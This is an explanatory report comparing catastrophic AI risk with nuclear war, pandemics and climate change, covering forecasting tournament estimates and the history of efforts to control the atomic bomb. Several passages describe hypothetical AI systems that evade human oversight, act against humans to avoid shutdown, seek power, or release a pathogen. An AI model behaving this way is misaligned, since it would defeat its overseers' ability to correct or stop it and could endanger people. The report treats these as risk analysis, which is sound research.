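# AI risk compared with nuclear, biological and environmental threats, and the record of international cooperation against them

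## What is being compared, and what counts as coordination?

Since 2023, scientists, company executives and senior officials have ranked the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) beside nuclear war and pandemics, and some have proposed managing them with institutions modelled on those for the older dangers. The best-known version of the comparison is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories held that the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) put the number of signatures at more than 350. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind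 and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. A few signatories had worked on the older threats, among them Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

The sentence makes a modest claim about priority, and leaves open whether an AI disaster is as likely as a nuclear war or would be as large. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and that AI called for the same level of effort. His claim about past cooperation needs its own evidence, because comparing the dangers doesn't show whether AI would be harder or easier than nuclear weapons to control by treaty.

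The proposals for institutions rest mostly on the historical claim. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) collects several. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards (accounting and inspections) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested something like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero think the two technologies are more different than alike.

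### Catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does serious harm on a worldwide scale, but researchers have not agreed on how serious the harm must be. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), gives two thresholds in use: ten million deaths (or ten trillion dollars of damage), and the death of a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people today. The influenza of 1918, the worst pandemic of the twentieth century, falls between them. Estimates of its toll run from 17.4 million to 100 million deaths, or about 1% to 5% of everyone then alive. Forecasting studies often use the higher threshold, so a repeat of that pandemic would not count as a catastrophe in their figures. Congress set no numerical threshold when it wrote the term into the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* in 2022. Its definition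 requires only that an event could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

An existential risk is narrower. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as one that threatens either the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. An asteroid ten kilometres across, the size of the one that struck 66 million years ago, is a plausible example, though some scholars think groups of people would survive it. Bostrom's definition also covers futures in which nobody dies early, such as one in which a stable world regime permanently blocks all further technological change. The American statute would not cover that case, because Congress defined existential risk only as the potential for human extinction. Bostrom's wider definition is more useful for AI, since people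 could survive but permanently lose the power to direct their own societies.

Nuclear war is the clearest case of a danger that can be catastrophic without being existential. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate by Xia and colleagues (2022) that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, chiefly because soot from burning cities would darken the sky for years and ruin harvests. Reisner and colleagues (2019) expect much less soot and a milder outcome. Even under the higher estimate, some three billion people would survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh judges it unlikely that such a war would directly cause extinction. It would be existential only if the survivors never rebuilt, and Bostrom points out that anyone who predicts this needs to explain what would stop them.

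How much it matters whether a catastrophe kills everyone or nearly everyone is an ethical question. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is larger than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the reverse, because only extinction also prevents every later generation from existing, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. His conclusion depends on giving great weight to people who do not yet exist. But people can want to prevent the 99% war without accepting that premise, and a government can have ample reason to seek a treaty without any view on extinction.

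### Three routes to an AI catastrophe

"AI risk" covers several quite different ways AI could cause harm, and writers classify them differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses six types, including cyber offence, geopolitical risk, and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Three routes to harm are enough for a comparison with older threats: misuse, loss of control, and conflict or accidents caused by competition. They differ in whether anyone wants the harm, and each most closely resembles a different older threat.

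In misuse, someone intends the harm and AI supplies skill they lacked. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) gives the example of cyberattacks. AI tools reduce the time, money and expertise needed for each stage of an attack, from scouting a target to writing the code that exploits a weakness, even where fully autonomous attacks remain limited. Biological weapons are the closest older parallel. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that advances in biology are already lowering the cost and training needed to make a dangerous agent, and that groups with near-apocalyptic aims have existed. One such group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out nerve-agent attacks. AI and biology are also both dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment has peaceful and harmful purposes. In Klyman and Piliero's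 example, an AI system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. It can happen without anyone intending harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a version in which developers build a system that plans better than people do but does not fully share their goals. The system might try to get around human oversight and then alter the environment on a large scale to pursue its own goals, with extinction as a side effect of its indifference. Of the three routes, this one connects most directly to human extinction. It is also the most disputed, and many leading researchers think it highly unlikely.

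Among older threats, the closest to loss of control of AI is probably the escape of an engineered organism. In 2024 a group of prominent biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic cells whose molecules are mirror images of those in all existing life. They feared that natural predators would not eat such cells and that immune systems would miss them. As with AI, the warning was about something that did not yet exist and that might be impossible to recall once it had spread. Unlike a bacterium, however, an AI system might plan how to defeat its containment.

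Competition is the route to harm in which rivals hurt each other, or everyone, because each fears falling behind. A state might hand military decisions to software it has not tested enough, or a company might shorten its safety checks to release a product first. FAS adds that even a limited cyber incident can cascade through connected systems and raise the risk that one government misreads another and escalates. The nuclear arms race is the parallel, especially the danger that a false alarm starts a war. Nuclear rivals also live with mutual vulnerability, meaning that each can do the other unacceptable harm and neither can prevent it. This gave Washington and Moscow a selfish reason to talk, but a state that hopes to win an AI race outright has less reason to do so.

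In practice the routes overlap. A company in a hurry is more likely to release a system that it cannot control or that criminals can misuse. But the routes call for different remedies. Restricting who may use a powerful model helps against misuse, though it does very little about a system that escapes from its developer. An agreement between two governments to slow down could ease the race without affecting a terrorist who has last year's model.

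How close any of this is depends partly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated from internal data that the company's AI agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March, with people still central to the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the office of Epoch AI, a research group. The six included the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the abilities most useful for building better AI were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

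### The older threats

Official and private lists of global dangers overlap but differ. The assessment that Congress ordered in 2022 covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, according to AEI, an American think tank. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids. Its only chapter on AI is about military decision-making, which belongs to the competition route, and it has no separate chapter on loss of control.

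The useful comparisons for AI risk are with threats that governments have jointly tried to contain, such as nuclear war and biological danger. Biological danger includes natural pandemics, modified pathogens that escape or are released, and the weapons programmes that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic alone could cause human extinction, and worries more about modified pathogens.

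Ozone loss and climate change are a different kind of threat because nobody set out to cause them. Industrial chemicals thinned the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light, and greenhouse gases from fuel, farming and industry warm the planet. The harm is a by-product of things people want, such as refrigeration and electricity. AI shares this feature, since most people who build it want its benefits.

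Asteroid impact is the natural threat in this comparison. No country causes it or gains from it, and no adversary can cheat. Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which shows what people can do about a danger when rivalry doesn't interfere.

### What counts as coordination

Coordination here means that states or companies change what they do on the understanding that others will do the same. Arms control is one form of it, and consists of agreed limits on the number, type, testing, spread or use of weapons. Coordination does not require a treaty. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that their governments would not use cyber operations to steal intellectual property, and this counts as an agreement even though no legislature ratified it.

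Agreements are hard to reach because of the collective action problem. Everyone gains if all parties show restraint, but each has an incentive to leave it to the others. Suppose two countries are each developing a powerful AI system, and proper safety testing would take six months. Both would be safer if both tested. If only one tests, it loses six months to its rival and still faces the danger from the rival's untested system. So each has a reason to skip the tests whatever it expects the other to do, and both can end up worse off than if they had agreed to test. Climate change poses the same problem for many more countries, since each pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but gets only a small share of the benefit.

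Whether an attempt at coordination succeeded is really four questions:

1. Was there an agreement?
2. Did the states that mattered join it?
3. Did they comply?
4. Did the danger fall because of it?

Which states matter depends on the danger. For AI, a major factor is compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together held more than two-thirds of the world's supply in 2024, so an agreement without either country would leave much of that supply uncovered, however many others signed.

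Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are complying. Inspectors can visit a site, satellites can photograph it, and states can exchange records and compare them. Without verification, a government that keeps its word cannot tell whether others are doing the same, and it is again tempted to cheat before they do. Not every agreement provides for verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has no international agency to carry out inspections.

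States that cannot agree on limits may still accept confidence-building measures, which make misunderstandings less likely without restricting anyone's capabilities. Examples include hotlines between capitals and the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other before dangerous naval manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments could adapt the idea to AI by notifying one another of dangerous incidents or the start of a large training run. Such measures would mainly address accidents and escalation, and would do little against terrorists or an AI system that its developers could not control.

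An agreement can exist while the danger keeps growing. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 and set 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels as a threshold. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that every year from 2015 to 2024 ranked among the warmest on record, and that the average for 2024 was 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 level. A single year above 1.5°C is not a permanent breach, but the danger rose during the agreement's first decade. For Paris, then, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the fourth is, so far, no. The agreement may have made warming smaller than it would otherwise have been. That is a weaker kind of success, and judging it requires an estimate of emissions in a world without the agreement.

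A record that looks good may also be hard to credit to coordination once the words "because of it" are applied. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023. The United States and Russia signed arms-control treaties over that period, but the Cold War also ended, so the numbers alone are not enough to tell how much of the reduction the treaties caused.

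## How likely is each catastrophe thought to be?

There are no past human extinctions to count, so every published probability rests partly on judgement. Perhaps the best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Ord considered unaligned AI, meaning roughly AI whose goals conflict with people's, the largest risk at 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He gave nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics 1 in 10,000. The rest of his total comes from two broader categories, unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30 and a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and dystopias at 1 in 50.

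Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, thought even that range too narrow, because people can reasonably disagree about these risks by factors of ten or more. He also noted that Ord doesn't fully define "unaligned AI". The 1 in 10 estimate might cover only a system that seizes power, or also a dictator misusing an obedient system and a slow handover of decisions to machines. If it covers only the first, Ord's figure for all AI risk would be higher.

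If the danger were the same every year, a 1 in 6 chance over the century would mean a yearly chance *r* of about 0.18%, from (1 − *r*)^100 = 5/6. Over thirty years that adds up to about 5%. But a constant rate is a poor assumption for AI. Few people think the systems of 2020 could have ended civilisation, so most of Ord's 1 in 10 must fall in later decades, and the 0.18% average may not match the risk in any actual year.

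Nearly four years after the book came out, Ord reassessed the four main threats. He thought climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading well below the worst scenario, partly because countries had acted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which meant the worst cases had always been less likely than previously thought. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a probable new arms race and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace.

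Ord saw both good and bad developments on pandemics and AI. Scientists had produced Covid vaccines within a year, faster than experts expected, but governments then spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Competition between large technology companies had increased the danger from AI, while new attention from governments had reduced it. Ord was also somewhat reassured that language models, unlike the game-playing systems he had worried about in 2020, are not inherently agents. That is less reassuring now that companies run language models as agents on research tasks that would take a person hours. None of these changes moved his rounded estimates far.

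### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) presented the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" estimated the chances of various disasters. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Superforecasters have a strong record of predicting events over short periods, mostly in geopolitics and economics.

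The tournament had four stages. Participants first gave their own forecasts and reasons, then joined teams that debated the questions and wrote up the best arguments for high and low forecasts. They could revise their forecasts as they went, and the published medians come mainly from the last stage.

Paying forecasters for accuracy is difficult when a question won't be settled until 2100. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned more for being close. They also offered prizes for good written reasoning, to give people a motive to share their arguments. Reciprocal scoring rewards predicting other people's opinions, which may not be the same skill as predicting events. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, there is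 some evidence that the two skills are correlated over short periods, but nobody knows whether they are over long ones.

In the table, a catastrophe is the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The experts in each of the first four rows are specialists in that threat. The AI figures come from Hadshar, the nuclear ones from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, and those for pathogens from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

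| Threat (median forecast, by 2100) | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for almost every threat, and the gap was wider for extinction than for catastrophe. For nuclear weapons, for example, the experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but more than seven times as high for extinction. The two groups apparently disagreed less about whether a nuclear war would happen than about whether anyone would survive it. For natural hazards other than disease, such as asteroids, superforecasters gave only a 0.05%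 chance of catastrophe and a 0.0043% chance of extinction.

Some of these medians are based on very few people. About 30 specialists answered on AI and 13 on nuclear weapons. The organisers asked about catastrophic pathogens only in surveys before and after the team debates, because they feared participants would spread dangerous ideas. Only seven biology specialists completed the second survey, which produced the 1% median for extinction by an engineered pathogen. Williams cautions that the group doesn't represent the field, partly because the organisers recruited some people for their interest in existential risk.

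### Why four months of argument changed so little

According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers had hoped that discussion would combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction and lead both groups to good shared estimates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

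Part of the explanation may be how the exercise was run. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained of hastily written notes, mostly anonymous team-mates and replies that took more than a week to arrive. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, so a better format might not have helped much.

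The people most and least worried about AI mostly agreed on 45 indicators of what would happen in the next few years, but they drew different conclusions about the rest of the century. With few near-term facts in dispute, neither side had much evidence that could persuade the other.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive don't explain most of the gap either. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labour) existed by 2070. AI experts put it at 2%, or 6% under the same assumption. The assumption therefore narrows the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold.

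The rest of the disagreement concerns what such a system would do and whether people could stop it. Sceptics in Hadshar's account argued that killing everyone would be difficult because millions of people live in remote places, an AI system would gain little by hunting them down, and humans would fight back. They also expected governments to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. More worried participants replied that people would be tempted to hand over those systems anyway for the sake of efficiency. They added that an AI system might act against humans to avoid being shut down, or use up resources that humans need to live, and that it might need to succeed only once. Neither position is easy to test in advance. Sceptics treat the difficulty of past attempts at mass killing as a guide, while worried participants doubt that it applies to something more capable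 than any past attacker.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological threats, perhaps because some people expect disasters by temperament. The three sets of estimates are therefore less independent than they look, though this doesn't show whose estimates are right.

### How the forecasters have done since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes are now known. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks of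 mathematics, knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

The follow-up doesn't support the conclusion that the experts were also right about AI risk. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and the typical individual in either did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. Accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk, so identifying the best short-run forecasters wouldn't settle which estimate of extinction risk to believe.

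The misses do weaken one reason for low estimates, which is doubt that advanced AI will come this century. Judging by their conditional answers, superforecasters without that doubt would put the chance of extinction at 1%, about four times their actual estimate but still well below the experts'.

A larger survey covered nuclear weapons alone. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the American public said 10%.

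Ten million deaths is about one-eightieth of the tournament's threshold, so this event should be considerably more likely. Yet the superforecasters of 2022 gave the far larger disaster a higher probability, 1.83% by 2050. Different people made the two estimates, and the tournament took place in the first months of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, which may have raised the earlier numbers. Even so, this inconsistency is a reason not to read much into a difference between 1% and 2%.

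### What the evidence looks like for each threat

Estimates of asteroid risk are based on physical evidence. If the 66 million years since the last ten-kilometre impact were the typical interval, the chance of another in any century would be about 1 in 660,000. A single event is weak evidence for a rate, but even if the rate were ten times higher, the chance would be only about 1 in 66,000 per century.

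Ord argues more generally that the risk from natural threats is probably low because humans have survived them for a very long time. The "rule of three" used by some tournament forecasters makes this precise: if something has not happened in *n* trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Our species is about 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries, so the combined risk of extinction from nature is probably below 0.1% a century. The argument covers only extinction, since people could have survived many collapses that would ruin a modern society. It also doesn't apply to dangers that people invented as recently as last century.

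**Pandemics.** Historical records give a usable rate for large outbreaks, though forecasters disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust old death tolls. Most teams that Williams describes put the annual chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period at 0.3% to 0.35%. If that rate stayed constant, the chance by 2100 would be 20–24%. Superforecasters lowered this to 3.63% for non-engineered pathogens, and biology specialists to 8.14%. They reasoned that vaccines, antibiotics and hygiene had reduced the risk, and that some of the worst past epidemics had struck populations with no earlier exposure to a disease already common elsewhere. Even with a historical rate to work from, forecasters used their judgement to lower the estimate by a factor of roughly two to six.

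Engineered pathogens have no such record to correct. Most teams started from a base rate of zero for most kinds of biological attack, then argued about how much easier technology would make attacks. They also disagreed about whether anyone would want a weapon so hard to aim.

**Nuclear war.** When the tournament took place, the world had gone 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe of the size in question. Under the rule of three, that record is compatible with any risk up to nearly 4% a year, and a 4% annual risk would make a catastrophe before 2100 almost certain. The record is too short to show whether deterrence is safe or people have been lucky. Some forecasters instead counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two uses of the weapon in 77 years. One team told the Forecasting Research Institute that the choice of starting rate alone could change the estimate tenfold or more.

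Near-misses help in estimating the risk of nuclear war, but someone has to judge which incidents count and how close each came to war, and some may still be secret. Disagreement about climate models of soot caused much of the spread in forecasters' estimates of extinction risk.

**AI.** No AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, and the technology has no long track record to learn from. Estimates therefore depend on arguments. Some people break these arguments into steps and multiply the probabilities. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose figures Hadshar reports, gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that plan and act strategically. Assuming each earlier step held, he gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build and deploy them, a 40% chance that systems that don't seek power would be much harder to build than ones that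 do but still look attractive, and a 65% chance that some power-seeking systems would cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars. These multiply to about 14%, and his estimate for the existential outcome was 5%.

Breaking the problem up this way lets a critic say exactly which step looks wrong. It also shows how much the result depends on the four estimates. Halving each one lowers the result to 0.8%, and no historical evidence shows which set is better.

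Capability tests are mostly relevant to the first of Carlsmith's steps. A gold-medal score in mathematics is evidence that systems able to plan complicated work may come sooner than forecasters thought. It is much weaker evidence about whether such a system would resist its operators, or whether anybody would put it in charge of a power grid. Tests can show that a danger is getting closer, and sometimes that today's models can't yet cause a particular harm, but estimating the probability of extinction from these results still requires an argument.

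The different kinds of evidence produce different patterns over time. The superforecasters' nuclear figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100 all work out to between about 0.05% and 0.06% a year, as they would if the risk of war were constant. Their figure for AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.01% in total, or roughly 0.001% a year, but the average over the period to 2050 is more than twenty times that rate. The arrival date mattered to their AI forecasts because the technology didn't exist yet.

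### Which is the greater danger, AI or nuclear war?

Estimates of each catastrophe's likelihood depend at least as much on what people are asked about as on who is asked. The ratios below are each source's AI figure divided by its nuclear figure.

| Source and outcome | AI | Nuclear | AI risk ÷ nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |
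| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 |
| Tournament experts, catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |
| Tournament superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.5 |

The experts and the superforecasters give very different probabilities of extinction, but they nearly agree on how many times more likely AI is than nuclear war to cause it. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters rank nuclear weapons as the most likely cause. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between threats, but AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war in Ord's figures and about five times as dangerous in the superforecasters'. Some of that difference comes from Ord's broader definition, which includes futures where people survive under permanent misrule, an outcome that AI seems more likely than nuclear war to cause.

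The experts' ratios also come from dividing AI specialists' estimates by those of nuclear specialists. Each group may be inclined to take its own subject seriously, or may have chosen it for that reason.

The case for placing AI risk beside nuclear war depends on whether the concern is mass death or only extinction. For hundreds of millions of deaths this century, the tournament offers some support for ranking the two about equally, with nuclear weapons perhaps ahead. For extinction, AI is ahead in every row.

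### Dangers that feed each other

The tables list AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens separately, but participants who thought AI might kill everyone named nuclear weapons and engineered diseases among the ways it could do so. A war that began with an AI system's mistake could count in either row or both, so adding the rows may count some disasters twice. Comparing the rows also hides how one danger can make another more likely.

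Ord described how this might work with disease. Language models could speed up the spread of biological know-how by teaching less skilled people, making it more likely that one of the very few people who want to cause a pandemic would be able to. Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubled the superforecasters' 0.8% for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen. The extra 0.8 percentage points would equal more than a third of their figure for AI, and the table doesn't show whether that figure already includes them.

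Williams found a puzzling mismatch in the experts' answers, which may come from this overlap. Biology specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 3%. But when they were asked how many biological attacks would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, their median answer was zero for both states and other groups. The two questions cover different periods, which accounts for some of the difference. The specialists may also not have connected their answers, or, Williams suggests, they may have had in mind a route that the questions left out, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen.

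Nuclear forecasters had the same difficulty, and listed the effect of advanced AI among the questions they couldn't settle. AI could also reduce the risk, since it might improve defences as well as attacks.

### Should anyone use these numbers?

One objection to these estimates is that nobody has shown that people can forecast events decades ahead, least of all events with no precedent. Even shorter-term forecasts are hard to assess. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but if the 20% estimate was right, there was still an 80% chance of that outcome.

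Another objection is that the estimates are inflated. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. People willing to spend months on a tournament about the end of the world may also be more inclined than most to think it likely. Critics also point to the optimiser's curse, in which whoever picks the largest of several uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too large by chance. Published estimates of extinction from AI in Hadshar's comparison range from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, a factor of 20,000, so the largest could be far too high.

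The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, estimates of the chance of extinction fell by six orders of magnitude, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out. People who think in percentages seem to choose 1% as a small number, though it is an enormous chance of extinction. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less easily swayed. That seems likely, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one could seriously distort their estimates.

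These criticisms apply most strongly to the exact figures, and especially to quoting one median as what "experts" believe. They don't show that the true risks are negligible. Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would progress may also have underestimated its risks, and a critic who offers a far smaller probability is also making a forecast, usually with no better record to support it.

Governments rank threats whenever they set a budget, with or without numbers, and numbers at least let people find out that they disagree. Vague wording can mislead, and Williams and colleagues give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. American military chiefs put its chance of success at 30%, but President Kennedy heard "a fair chance", which he reportedly found encouraging. In a 2018 survey, readers interpreted "a real possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%.

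People can also use these estimates to compare remedies. The nuclear experts in the 2024 survey thought that a secure crisis network linking the leaders of nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter, and that six policies together would halve it. The superforecasters put the risk at a fifth of the experts' estimate but roughly agreed about the remedies, expecting the same six policies to cut it by 42%.

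Experts and superforecasters in the tournament were also asked how to divide extra resources among the threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. In the final survey, superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on any of these threats. They may have thought AI was the smaller danger but more neglected.

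## What happened when governments tried to put the atomic bomb under international control?

In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, American officials proposed that no country should own one and that an international body should run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and when influential Americans considered giving up their country's monopoly. The attempt failed within a year. A few physicists had tried to contain the danger even earlier by keeping their research secret.

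### Szilárd's campaign for secrecy

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If each reaction between a neutron and an atom set off more than one further reaction, the energy released would grow exponentially. He saw that this might make a bomb possible, and in 1936 he gave his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Nobody yet knew of a material that could sustain such a reaction. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms.

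Szilárd meant to warn the physicists most likely to think of a nuclear chain reaction, but a bad cold delayed him. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it independently within about a week. Szilárd asked Fermi and Joliot-Curie not to publish. Joliot-Curie refused, and in April 1939 his team in Paris published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later German scientists held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office started a bomb project.

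Fermi also resisted, but eventually withheld his finding that graphite worked well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. In May 1940 another physicist, Louis Turner, sent Szilárd a draft paper on how to make the element now called plutonium. Szilárd realised that chemists could separate plutonium from uranium, which is far easier than separating uranium's two main forms. Turner agreed to delay publication.

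It is hard to tell how much this silence achieved. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and never corrected the mistake, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Fermi's result might have shown them the error. But Soviet scientists published an accurate measurement in a prominent journal in 1940, and the Germans don't appear to have noticed it. German physicists also worked out the potential of plutonium independently in July 1940, two months after Turner's letter.

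Katja Grace examined Szilárd's campaign in a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to check the popular story that he foresaw the danger years ahead and reduced it (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Grace found limited or ambiguous success at best. His efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others could use their work. MIRI cautioned that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions, but they fit the graphite and plutonium episodes well.

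Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from scientific journals.

### How fast the secrets leaked

By 1942 the American government had replaced the physicists' voluntary secrecy with military security and was building the bomb. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and used roughly 0.4% of the country's economic output in 1944. Ord estimates that key ideas from the American and British programmes still reached the Soviet Union roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough.

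A British committee reported in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible. John Cairncross, private secretary to a minister, sent Moscow a summary of the findings in September, about when American scientists first saw them. American chemists isolated plutonium in early 1941, and Soviet scientists learned in March 1943 that it was useful for a bomb. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had joined the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a very detailed account of the design used at Nagasaki. One Soviet estimate put the total intelligence gathered at 10,000 typewritten pages.

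Ord warns AI developers against building a very powerful system first and working out how to control it just before it is finished. Even with security as good as that at Los Alamos, he argues, rivals would be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time left for safety. He concludes that safety research has to happen alongside the rest of the development work.

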